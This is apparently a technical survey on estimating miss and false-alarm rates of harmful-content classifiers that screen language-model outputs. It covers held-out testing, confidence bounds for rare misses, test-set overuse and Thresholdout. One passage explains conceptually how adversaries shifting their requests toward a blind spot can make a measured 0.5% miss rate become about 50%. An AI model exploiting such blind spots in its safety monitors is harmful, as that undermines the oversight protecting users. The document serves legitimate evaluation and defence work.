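# Held-Out Error Estimates for Harmful-Content Classifiers Facing Adaptive Adversaries

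## Screening classifiers, expected risk and empirical risk

A screening classifier is a machine-learning model that scores a piece of text for harmfulness and blocks it when the score passes a threshold. Companies that offer large language models to the public run these classifiers alongside them because models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes comply anyway. Some classifiers examine the user's request before the model answers, but we are mainly concerned here with those that examine the answer. To estimate how often a classifier will fail, its developers run it on labelled examples that were kept out of its training and calculate the percentage it misclassifies.

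### From a score to a block

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and an output classifier can check the answer as it is written. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an openly available classifier of this kind. After each new token, it computes the probability that the answer so far is harmful, given the prompt. A stopping rule ends the stream if that probability is at least 0.975 after any one token, or at least 0.70 after two tokens in a row. A stop is final, and the user gets the whole answer only if the rule never fires. Other systems use a single cut-off, including the output classifier built at the AI company Anthropic and described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

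Applications can respond to a high score in ways other than blocking. *PGuard* (2026), which covers both requests and answers, lets the application choose whether to report flagged content, interrupt it or steer the model elsewhere. The person relying on a threshold does not always set it. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), OpenAI's Moderation API returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, plus a yes-or-no flag whose threshold OpenAI does not disclose.

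Most of what follows uses only the final verdict, blocked or passed, and so ignores errors of timing. Lenin and colleagues point out that a streaming classifier can fire on an opening that would have stayed harmless, or fire only after the user has already seen the harmful part. The usual scoring counts the first error as an ordinary false alarm and the second as a success.

### Misses and false alarms

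The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier lets through. The false alarm rate, also called the false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Both depend on where the developer sets the threshold.

Take twenty labelled outputs. The classifier gives the ten harmful ones scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.41 and 0.23, and the ten harmless ones scores of 0.77, 0.58, 0.46, 0.30, 0.21, 0.13, 0.09, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. Three possible thresholds give these results:

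| Threshold | Harmful outputs passed | Miss rate | Harmless outputs blocked | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.80 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

No threshold brings both the miss rate and the false alarm rate to zero, because some harmless outputs score higher than some harmful ones. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, from blocking everything (no misses, 100% false alarms) to passing everything (100% misses, no false alarms). Reducing both at once requires a better classifier, one that separates the two groups' scores more widely. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the false alarm rate over all thresholds.

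The same trade-off appears in real measurements. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built an output classifier that labels each token and stops the answer once k tokens have been labeled harmful. As they raised k, the share of harmful answers that got through rose from about 1% to about 9%, while the share of stopped answers that were harmless fell from about 16% to about 2%. They suggest a small k for a children's service, where missing a harmful answer is the worse mistake, and a larger k for a customer-service bot.

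Error rates are easy to confuse with error counts. On its benchmark, the multilingual version of HaloGuard has a higher miss rate (7.5%) than false alarm rate (6.1%), but it made only 360 misses and 1,482 false alarms, because harmless answers outnumber harmful ones about five to one. The imbalance would be larger still on ordinary traffic, where harmful answers are presumably much rarer.

### Expected risk

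Write x for an output together with the prompt it answers, y for its true label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and f(x) for the classifier's verdict (1 for block, 0 for pass). A loss function, loss(f(x), y), puts a price on each combination of verdict and truth. The simplest one charges 1 for any mistake and 0 otherwise. Let D be the probability distribution from which the cases come. The expected risk of the classifier is then its average loss over that whole distribution:

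R_D(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)]

where E means the average over pairs (x, y) drawn from D. This is the standard definition, and Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, build their textbook account of prediction on it. If D contains only harmful outputs and each mistake costs 1, the expected risk is simply the miss rate. If a share π of the outputs is harmful, and misses and false alarms carry different costs, it becomes

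R_D(f) = π × (cost of a miss) × (miss rate) + (1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm) × (false alarm rate).

Under this formula, choosing a threshold commits the developer to a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose that one output in a hundred is harmful, that a false alarm has a loss of 1, and that the rates in the table above hold. If a miss has a loss of 10, the threshold of 0.80 has the lowest expected risk (0.05, against 0.22 for 0.50 and 0.50 for 0.20). If the loss is 100, the threshold of 0.50 has the lowest risk. If it is 1,000, the threshold of 0.20 does, and the developer should either accept blocking half of all harmless answers or find a better classifier.

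The distribution D is hard to specify, and a classifier's miss rate depends on it. With its thresholds held constant, the English version of HaloGuard missed 6.4% of the harmful answers in one public benchmark, 7.0% in another, 21.1% in a third and 30.1% in a fourth. Each figure is the miss rate on one particular collection of answers, not the classifier's miss rate in general. For a classifier of outputs, that collection depends on which language model answered, who was asking and what they asked for.

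An expected risk also weights every case by its probability. If a kind of output occurs once in a million draws, the classifier can get it wrong every time and add only a millionth to the error rate. Lenin and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem when choosing a stopping rule. Some candidate rules did well on the benchmarks even though they could never fire on a very short harmful answer, because most test sets contain too few such answers to affect the average. They excluded those rules by hand.

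The label y may also be unreliable, because it records somebody's judgement. The HaloGuard team reviewed 3,107 apparent errors of an intermediate version and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the test data and 18.1% to disagreement over policy, with some overlap. About two thirds were genuine mistakes by the model.

### Empirical risk and the memorising classifier

Nobody can compute an expected risk directly, because nobody has D. A developer has a finite sample S of n labelled examples, and can compute the average loss on those:

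R_S(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x_1), y_1) + … + loss(f(x_n), y_n)]

This is the empirical risk. Replacing the unknown expectation with the sample average goes back to early work on pattern recognition. Hardt and Recht credit the proposal to Highleyman and regard that step as the origin of modern machine learning. They call the difference R_D(f) − R_S(f), the amount by which the sample understates the risk, the generalisation gap.

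Training adjusts a model until its empirical risk is small, and evaluation reports the empirical risk as an estimate of the expected risk. Problems arise when the same sample is used for both.

*Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, describes an extreme case, a spam filter that stores every message a user has marked as spam and discards any new message that matches a stored one. A screening classifier built the same way, from 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless outputs, would block exact copies of the harmful ones. It would make no mistakes on its training set, so its empirical risk would be 0. But a language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so the classifier would miss close to 100% of fresh harmful outputs. If half of the fresh outputs are harmful, its expected risk would be about 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

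A classifier overfits when it fits the training sample more closely than the distribution behind it. Modern neural networks can even memorise the sample. Hardt and Recht describe an experiment on a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. With the correct labels, a common type of network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and between roughly 86% and 89% on new ones, depending on the training method. When every label was replaced with a random one, the training loss still fell to zero, but the error on new images was 90%, the same as guessing. Because training error was zero in both cases, an evaluator could not use it to distinguish the useful classifier from the useless one.

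There is also a general reason why training error tends to come out too low, and it needs no memorisation. Let f* be the classifier with the lowest expected risk among all those the training procedure could produce, and let f̂ be the one it does produce, by picking the lowest empirical risk on S. On S, f̂ does at least as well as f*, since that is how training picked it. On D, f* does at least as well as f̂, by definition. And because f* does not depend on S, its empirical risk averages out, over many random samples from D, to its expected risk. Putting these together:

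average of R_S(f̂) ≤ R_D(f*) ≤ average of R_D(f̂).

So the training error of the chosen classifier is, on average, at or below its true error. Real training does not find the exact minimum, but it still tends to make the training error lower than the true error.

### Training, validation and test sets

The remedy is to test the classifier on examples that played no part in producing it. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this division of the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that it works because, once the classifier is fixed, estimating its error on new examples amounts to estimating a mean, provided that those examples are drawn independently from D.

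In practice, developers divide their data into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions of the model and adjust any remaining settings, such as the threshold, and keep the test set for the end. Li and colleagues split their roughly 29,000 examples 8:1:1 and chose k, their number of harmful tokens, from 1 to 10 by performance on the validation set. *TRACE* (2026), another study of classifiers that follow an answer as it appears, likewise uses validation data to set the threshold for one of its comparison methods, then keeps that threshold fixed for the test.

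Choosing a threshold is a form of training, so it needs its own data. The HaloGuard team had picked their two thresholds by searching for the best results on the same benchmarks they were going to report. To measure how much this raised their scores, they split each benchmark in half, chose the thresholds on one half and scored the other. Their F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of blocked answers that are really harmful, fell from 83.6 to 83.3. A small drop is expected with only two thresholds to tune. Separate thresholds for each benchmark would have inflated the score by about three points. The 83.3 is probably still slightly too high, because the team had also used errors on these benchmarks as seeds for new training examples. They screened out copies of the test items, but splitting the benchmarks afterwards cannot undo the influence of those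 errors on training.

When labelled data are scarce, a tenth of them may be too few to measure the error rate reliably, so developers usually use cross-validation. With 1,000 examples and five "folds", the developer trains on 800 and tests on the other 200, does this five times so that every example is tested exactly once, and averages the five error rates. According to *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), this average tends to slightly overestimate the final model's error, because each of the five models learns from fewer examples than the final one will.

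Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the model at hand. They also found that the standard confidence intervals can be much too narrow. Someone comparing training methods may not need the error rate of a specific model, but a developer about to deploy a classifier does, and a separate test set estimates it more directly if there are enough examples to fill one.

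### Ten misses in two thousand

Suppose a developer trains an output classifier, sets its threshold on validation data, and then leaves both fixed. She runs the classifier on a held-out set of 2,000 harmful outputs, and it blocks 1,990 and passes 10. With a loss of 1 for each miss, the empirical risk is 10/2,000 = 0.005, a miss rate of 0.5%.

The 0.5% miss rate is invented and optimistic. The English HaloGuard missed 19.5% of harmful answers across its six benchmarks combined. The invented rate doesn't measure false alarms, because all 2,000 outputs were harmful. As a forecast, it means that about 50 of the next 10,000 harmful outputs drawn from the same distribution will reach a user.

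Those 2,000 outputs date from before anyone outside the company had encountered the classifier. After release, people who want the blocked material will find that some of their attempts fail, and they will change what they ask for and how they ask for it. Should the developer still expect a miss rate of 0.5% once people are trying to get past the classifier?

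## When a held-out error rate is an unbiased estimate

The developer's figure of 0.5% estimates an expected risk. The three-line proof that this estimate is unbiased rests on four premises. People who adapt to a deployed classifier to get past it break one of them, so the figure may no longer apply.

### The proof and its premises

Call the held-out set T, to keep it apart from the training sample S, and let it contain n pairs (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n). R_T(f) is the average loss of the classifier f on T, and D is the distribution the developer wants to know about, that of the outputs her classifier will have to screen. Let y be the label that somebody gave an output and y* the correct one, and let harm(f(x), y*) be the damage that the verdict f(x) really does. Then

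(a) E[R_T(f)] = (1/n) × (E[loss(f(x_1), y_1)] + … + E[loss(f(x_n), y_n)])

(b) = R_D(f)

(c) = E[harm(f(x), y*)]

where the first E averages over all the held-out sets that the developer might have drawn. Step (a) needs no premise, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The other two steps need these:

1. The held-out examples come from D. Step (b) uses this to replace each of the n terms with R_D(f).
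2. The developer chose f independently of T. Step (b) uses this too, since it treats f as a fixed function while T varies.
3. The labels are right, so that y = y*. Step (c) uses this.
4. The loss is the harm that one cares about. Step (c) uses this as well.

Seldin's (2025) proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* stops at (b), as textbook proofs usually do, and he explains that step by exchangeability. If the classifier was chosen without using T, any future example could have replaced one in T without changing anything else. The argument fails if such a swap would have led the developer to pick a different classifier.

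The proof makes no assumptions about what kind of classifier f is, so f can be a keyword list or a neural network that has memorised its training data. The proof also doesn't require the held-out examples to be independent of one another. Two thousand near-copies of one randomly drawn output would still give an unbiased estimate, but it would be nearly useless because it would be about as noisy as an estimate from a single output.

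### Four examples from content screening

Suppose all 2,000 held-out outputs are in English, but after release a tenth of the harmful outputs are in other languages. If the classifier misses 0.5% of harmful outputs in English and 20% in the other languages, its miss rate in use is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.45%, almost five times the estimate. Premise 1 has failed, and no statistic computed on T could detect this, because T contains only English outputs. The mix of outputs can change in this way without an adversary, and differences in the mix also explain why HaloGuard's miss rate varied from one public benchmark to another.

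Premise 2 fails if the developer trains ten versions of the classifier, runs them all on the same 2,000 outputs and reports the lowest miss rate. If each version has a true miss rate of 0.5% and they make their mistakes independently, each will miss 10 outputs on average. The luckiest of the ten will miss only about 5.5 on average, so the reported rate will average 0.27%. Real versions share many of their mistakes, which makes the bias smaller. Seldin warns that calling some data a test set does not make estimates on it unbiased, because somebody may still have used the data to choose a classifier.

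Wrong labels distort the error estimate most when misses are rare. If ten of the 2,000 outputs labeled harmful were in fact harmless, and the classifier correctly passed them, they would account for all ten misses. Labeling harmful outputs as harmless hides misses. For example, annotators might label a borderline answer, such as dangerous instructions with a few steps missing, as harmless. A classifier trained on the same annotators' labels will probably pass the answer too, and the test will count that as correct.

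People disagree about borderline cases. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for safety classifiers. The new labels matched the old ones on 72% of the prompts. Where several people had labelled the same prompt, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The study covered users' prompts, not model outputs. The team picked prompts that a classifier was unsure about, so a random sample would presumably show less disagreement.

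A language model can be a worse annotator still. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the model Haiku rated about 1.25 million comments on news articles. It flagged 65.1% of the comments that the reference labels marked as toxic and 18.8% of the rest. Since toxic comments were a small minority, these rates imply that only about 22% of the flagged comments were toxic by the reference labels. A developer who used the flagged comments as her harmful examples would record a miss rate of about 78% for a classifier that always agreed with the reference labels.

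Measuring the annotator's own errors helps. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), in an experiment on the safety of a language model's answers, uses one sample with both reference labels and a judge model's labels, and another with only the judge's labels. The doubly labelled sample can be used to estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct for it.

As for premise 4, a loss of 1 for every miss gives a trivial leak the same weight as a detailed recipe. The miss rate is 0.5% whether the ten misses are all remarks found in any school chemistry book or all complete instructions for making a poison.

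### How far a single estimate can be from the truth

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true error rate. Seldin points out that a single held-out example gives an unbiased estimate, even though that estimate is always either 0% or 100%. Precision depends on the number of examples and on their independence, which unbiasedness does not require.

For n independent examples and a true miss rate p, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from p) is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the classifier misses 10 of 2,000 examples, the estimate is 0.005, and using it in place of the unknown p gives a standard error of 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points. The textbook 95% confidence interval, known as the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.19% to 0.81% in this example.

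The Wald interval is unreliable when errors are rare. If the classifier had missed nothing, the interval would have zero width, implying that the miss rate was known to be exactly zero. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated high-performing text classifiers with fewer than 50 test cases and found that nominal 95% Wald intervals sometimes contained the true value 60% of the time or less. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals for small evaluations, or the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards one half. For the running example, the Wilson interval is 0.27% to 0.92%.

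The Clopper-Pearson interval is an exact alternative, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies to harmful outputs. For the running example of 10 misses in 2,000, the interval is 0.24% to 0.92%. If the true miss rate were 0.24%, the probability of 10 or more misses would be 2.5%, and if it were 0.92%, the probability of 10 or fewer would be 2.5%. The developer's forecast of 50 misses in the next 10,000 harmful outputs should therefore be read as a long-run average of between 24 and 92.

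A cruder tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which matters mainly because so much of the theory builds on it. For any loss between 0 and 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of T,

R_D(f) ≤ R_T(f) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the added margin is 2.7 percentage points, so the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3.2%. This bound is much weaker than the exact interval because its margin is the same whatever the observed error rate, so it has to be wide enough for rates near 50%, where estimates vary most. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) describes Hoeffding's bound as extremely loose for probabilities near 0 or 1, and instead uses the related Chernoff bound, which tightens much faster for such probabilities as the sample grows.

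These calculations assume 2,000 independent outputs, but developers often generate several outputs from the same prompt. Anglin uses a standard correction, called the design effect, for several texts by the same person. If the examples come in groups of B, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(B − 1). Suppose the 2,000 outputs are 20 answers to each of 100 prompts, and ρ is 0.1. The factor is then 2.9, so the test is only as precise as one with about 690 independent examples, and the standard error rises from 0.16 to 0.27 percentage points.

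Repairing premise 4 with a better loss function also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose that nine of the ten misses were trivial, with a harm of 1 each, and one was a detailed recipe with a harm of 1,000. The average harm per output is 1,009/2,000, or about 0.50. Its standard error is also about 0.50, because nearly the whole estimate comes from one output. The developer can therefore end up with an unbiased estimate of the right quantity that is too imprecise to use.

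### Measuring very low miss rates

If the classifier had blocked all 2,000 outputs, the estimated miss rate would be 0%, but the true rate could still be above zero. A classifier with miss rate p blocks n independent harmful outputs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate, which is the highest rate at which a perfect score would still occur at least 5% of the time. When p is small, the bound is close to ln(20)/n, or about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. For n = 2,000, the bound is about 0.15%.

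Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that never occurred in a drug's trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes ln(100), or 4.6, and the upper bound for the developer's perfect score rises to 0.23%.

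Estimating a very low rate requires many more examples than putting an upper bound on it, because almost all the information comes from the misses, which are few. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue that the margin of error should be judged relative to the rate itself. A margin of 0.1 percentage points is good for a rate of 5% but useless for a rate of 0.01%. The middle columns of this table give their sample sizes for a 95% Wald interval, and the last column follows from the rule of three.

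| True miss rate | Harmful outputs needed for a margin of ±50% of the rate | Harmful outputs needed for ±10% | Harmful outputs, all blocked, that give this rate as the 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,500 | 38,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 380,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 150,000 | 3.8 million | 30,000 |

Each tenfold reduction in the miss rate requires ten times as many examples. The requirement in the last column is also hard to meet, because a classifier with a true miss rate of 0.01% has only a 5% chance of blocking 30,000 harmful outputs in a row. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.001% has about a 74% chance.

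Only harmful outputs count towards these totals because, as Anglin notes, the sample size for the share of positives caught is the number of positives. If one output in a hundred is harmful, a developer who samples ordinary outputs has to label about 200,000 of them to find 2,000 harmful ones, and about 15 million to find the 150,000 in the bottom row. She will be tempted to have a model write harmful outputs instead, which saves labelling but puts premise 1 in doubt.

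Nazeri and colleagues had the same problem when estimating how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. In one of their examples, random sampling found no harmful answers, so the lower end of the exact interval was zero. They then searched for harmful answers directly and added up the probabilities that the model assigned to them, which gives a lower bound above zero without an enormous sample. The method requires computing the probability of each answer, which nobody can do for the requests that the public will make.

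### Bounds that cover every classifier at once

A developer could also try to do without a held-out set by proving that the training error cannot be far below the true error. Premise 2 fails here because training uses the sample to choose the classifier. Uniform convergence bounds address this by limiting the gap between sample error and true error for all the classifiers that training could have produced, which includes the chosen one.

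Hoeffding's margin grows slowly with the number of candidate classifiers. Suppose M classifiers are all fixed before anyone sees the sample of n examples. The probability that at least one of them has a misleading sample error is at most the sum of the M separate probabilities, so allowing each a failure probability of δ/M keeps the total to at most δ. The margin then becomes √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)). For 2,000 examples and 95% confidence, it is 2.7 percentage points for one classifier, 3.6 for ten and 6.5 for a million.

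Most training procedures choose from infinitely many classifiers, and the sum is then useless. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis got past this by counting patterns of verdicts instead. However many classifiers a class contains, they can label n examples in at most 2^n ways, and often in far fewer. The VC dimension of a class, d, is the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible way. Take all the rules of the form "block if the score is at least t". A threshold can give one output either verdict. Given two outputs with different scores, however, no threshold blocks the lower-scoring one and passes the other, so d = 1. The version of the bound that Seldin proves holds for every classifier in the class at once, with a margin of

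√(8 × ln(2 × ((2n)^d + 1)/δ)/n).

With 2,000 labelled examples and 95% confidence, the margin for the threshold rules is 22 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a threshold fixed in advance. Bounds designed specifically for thresholds give a smaller margin than 22 points. A linear classifier that uses 100 features has d = 101. Its margin is 66 points with 20,000 training examples, and reducing that to 2.7 would take about 19 million. In simulations with 5,000 examples, *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) obtained an average upper bound on the risk of 0.239 from Hoeffding's inequality and 0.441 from a VC-type bound. With 200 examples or fewer, the VC-type bound was 1, which is uninformative.

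The problem is even worse for large neural networks, because they can fit even random labels, and a bound that covers everything such a network could have learned has to allow for that. Seldin also proves that if d is infinite, then for every sample size there are distributions on which the largest gap between true and sample error in the class averages at least 25 percentage points. The held-out bound avoids these problems because it has no term for the complexity of the classifier. The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) first fixes the trained network, then applies Hoeffding's inequality to the held-out examples.

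Uniform bounds have the advantage of not requiring premise 2. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) observe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if a sample is large enough to guarantee accuracy for a whole class of classifiers, it does not matter how the analyst chooses among them, even if she looks at the data repeatedly while choosing. Uniform bounds still require premise 1, because they hold for only one distribution.

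### The developer's adaptivity and the adversary's

Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. In adaptive data analysis, as Dwork and colleagues use the term, an analyst decides what to try next after seeing earlier results on the same data. In security, an adaptive attacker decides what to try next after seeing how the defence responds.

The developer violates premise 2 if she revises the classifier after seeing its score on T, because f then depends on T. Step (b) fails, and the gap between the held-out and true error rates can grow with every revision. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021), this gap can reach the order of √(t/n) after t models. The developer can fix this herself by drawing a fresh sample from the same source and testing the final version on it once.

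An adaptive adversary can make premise 1 false even when f is independent of T. People change their requests in response to what the classifier blocks, so the outputs it has to screen come to depend on f. A fresh sample from the old source does not correct the estimate, and a larger one only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Suppose that the developer's ten misses were all of one kind, which the classifier never catches and which made up 0.5% of harmful outputs before release. If people who want the blocked material shift their requests until half of the harmful outputs are of that kind, the miss rate will be about 50%. Her interval of 0.24% to 0.92% will still be correct for the distribution that her held-out examples came from.

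## Overfitting to the held-out set through repeated use

Premise 2 is that the developer chose her classifier without using the held-out set T. She will probably run several versions on T, keep the one with the lowest miss rate, adjust its threshold, drop a feature that doesn't seem to help, and run it again. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists several widely used image and language models whose released code picks settings on the same data that the developers report results on. The Constitutional Classifiers papers also describe settings tuned on attack test data. Reusing T this way tends to make the reported error rate too low, by an amount that depends largely on whether the developer listed her versions in advance or designed each one after seeing earlier scores.

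### The best of a hundred classifiers

Suppose a developer has 100 classifiers, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 harmful outputs. Each one misses 50 outputs on average, with a standard deviation of 6.9, or 0.69 percentage points. If the classifiers make their mistakes independently, the lowest of the 100 results will be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average. The classifier with the lowest result will have a measured miss rate of about 5% − 2.5 × 0.69% = 3.3% (the exact binomial calculation gives 3.4%), although it is no better than the other 99. The usual 95% confidence interval for 33 misses out of 1,000 is 2.3% to 4.6%, which excludes the true rate.

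Each of the 100 error estimates is unbiased on its own, but reporting only the lowest introduces a downward bias. Choosing among 100 thresholds for a single classifier has the same effect in principle, but the bias is smaller because neighbouring thresholds give almost identical classifications.

The developer can keep the old sample instead of drawing a fresh one and correct for the number of candidates, using the sum of failure probabilities from the previous section. Each of the 100 classifiers gets a failure probability of 0.05/100. For 33 misses in 1,000, this raises the upper confidence bound from 4.4% to 5.6%, which is above the true rate.

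Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect on 36,000 trained models across two image benchmarks and three language tasks. In each run they trained 30 randomly chosen configurations of one model, picked the best by validation accuracy and the best by test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set. In 48% of the runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, picking by test accuracy gained nothing, nearly always because both methods picked the same configuration. The figure was only 13% on a small language task, recognising paraphrases. For 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. They also found that tuning every model on the test set barely changed the models' ranking. The stable ranking is reassuring for someone comparing methods, but a developer who has to say how many harmful outputs will get through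 needs the error rate itself.

### When each candidate depends on earlier scores

The correction for 100 candidates works because the developer could have listed them all before seeing any scores. If she instead uses each classifier's score to design the next one, the correction must also cover every classifier she would have built if the scores had been different, even though she tests only 100.

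Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, count the classifiers a developer could end up testing if she uses earlier scores to choose the next one. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, so if she follows a fixed rule, there are up to (n + 1)^(k − 1) possible classifiers for round k. With n = 1,000 and k = 100, that is about 10^297. Hoeffding's margin grows from 6.2 percentage points for a fixed list of 100 classifiers to 59 points.

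A crude procedure can overfit to a held-out set even when the classifiers guess at random. A developer scores 1,000 such classifiers on 1,000 held-out examples, half of them harmful. She reverses the verdicts of every classifier that scores below 50%, then lets all 1,000 vote on each example. The classifiers now average about 51.3% on the held-out examples, purely by luck. The majority vote combines these small advantages and scores about 79%, but it would score 50% on new examples. This takes only one adaptive step, because the developer uses the earlier scores only once, to build the final vote. Combining k models selectively is one way to reach the gap of order √(k/n) mentioned earlier. For a fixed list of k models, according to Mania and colleagues, the error is only on the order of √(log(k)/n).

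She could avoid the problem by drawing a new held-out set for every round, but then the amount of labelled data grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, asked whether one sample could safely answer many adaptive questions. They showed that it can if the answers contain carefully chosen noise. Ignoring constants, these are the sample sizes for answering m questions, each to within τ of the truth:

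| How the analyst gets her answers | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| All questions fixed in advance, exact averages | log(m)/τ² |
| Adaptive questions, independent noise added to each answer | √m × (log m)^(3/2)/τ^(5/2) |
| Adaptive questions in r rounds, with an algorithm that detects overfitting | r × log(m)/τ² |

### Thresholdout

A year later, Dwork and colleagues published a simpler method called Thresholdout, or the reusable holdout. The developer can use her training set freely, but she can consult the held-out set only through an algorithm. If she wants to know the miss rate of a candidate, the algorithm works as follows:

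1. It calculates the candidate's miss rate on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the gap between the two rates with a threshold, to which it has added random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training miss rate. The developer learns only that the two rates roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out miss rate plus fresh noise, draws new noise for the threshold, and subtracts one from a budget B.
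5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

For example, with a threshold of 4 percentage points, a candidate that misses 1% of the training examples and 2.5% of the held-out ones will most likely get the answer "1%". If it instead misses 9% of the held-out examples, the answer will be near 9%, such as 8.7%.

The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, meaning replacing any one held-out example would barely change the probability of any answer. The developer's next candidate depends on T only through these answers, so it cannot depend much on any single example in T. Dwork and colleagues proved that a classifier chosen this way will, with high probability, have nearly the same error rate on T as on D.

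The guarantee covers a sequence of m queries, where a query overfits if its average on the training set differs from its true average by more than τ/2. If the held-out set is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of its true average until B queries have overfitted. The number of queries m can be exponential in the size n of the held-out set, but B has to grow more slowly than n². The developer can therefore ask very many queries as long as the training set already gives roughly the right answer to most of them.

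For 100 queries, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, Thresholdout would need a held-out set T of about 55 million examples, using the constants in the theorem. By Hoeffding's inequality, drawing a fresh held-out set for each query would take only about 166,000 examples in total. Thresholdout needs fewer examples than fresh sets when there are far more queries. For a million queries with the same budget, it needs about 110 million examples, compared with 3.5 billion for fresh sets. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's values for direct use, and chose less cautious ones in their own experiment.

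In that experiment, the training set and the held-out set each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 attributes. The attributes were random noise and the labels were coin tosses, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, picked the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and combined them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on an ordinary held-out set was over 63%. When the analyst could check correlations only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 percentage points, the classifier no longer overfitted to the held-out set, and its reported accuracy was within about 4 points of its true accuracy. In a second version, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout.

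An error of 4 percentage points matters little for an accuracy near 50%, but it makes the method nearly useless for estimating rare misses. If a classifier misses nothing in training and 3% of the held-out outputs, the method would usually return a miss rate of 0%, although 3% is six times the rate of 0.5% the developer hoped for. The developer could lower the threshold and add less noise, but would then need a much larger held-out set to keep the guarantee.

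Better algorithms are unlikely to remove all limits on reusing a held-out set. The 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues cites proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm that accurately answers more than about n² adaptive queries using a sample of size n needs a running time exponential in the dimension of the data. Thresholdout is consistent with this result because it limits only the queries that overfit and answers the rest from the training set.

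### Evidence from benchmarks and competitions

Machine-learning researchers have reused some test sets for many years without any such protection. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined two of the most popular, from the image collections CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing models on them. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

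If overfitting to the old test sets caused such drops, later models should have been affected most, since their designers had seen more earlier results. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the models' ranking hardly changed. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. To check this, they built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, varying only how many human labellers had to agree that an image showed the object. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points. A small change in how correctly labelled images were selected, which is a failure of premise 1, thus moved accuracy by about 14 points.

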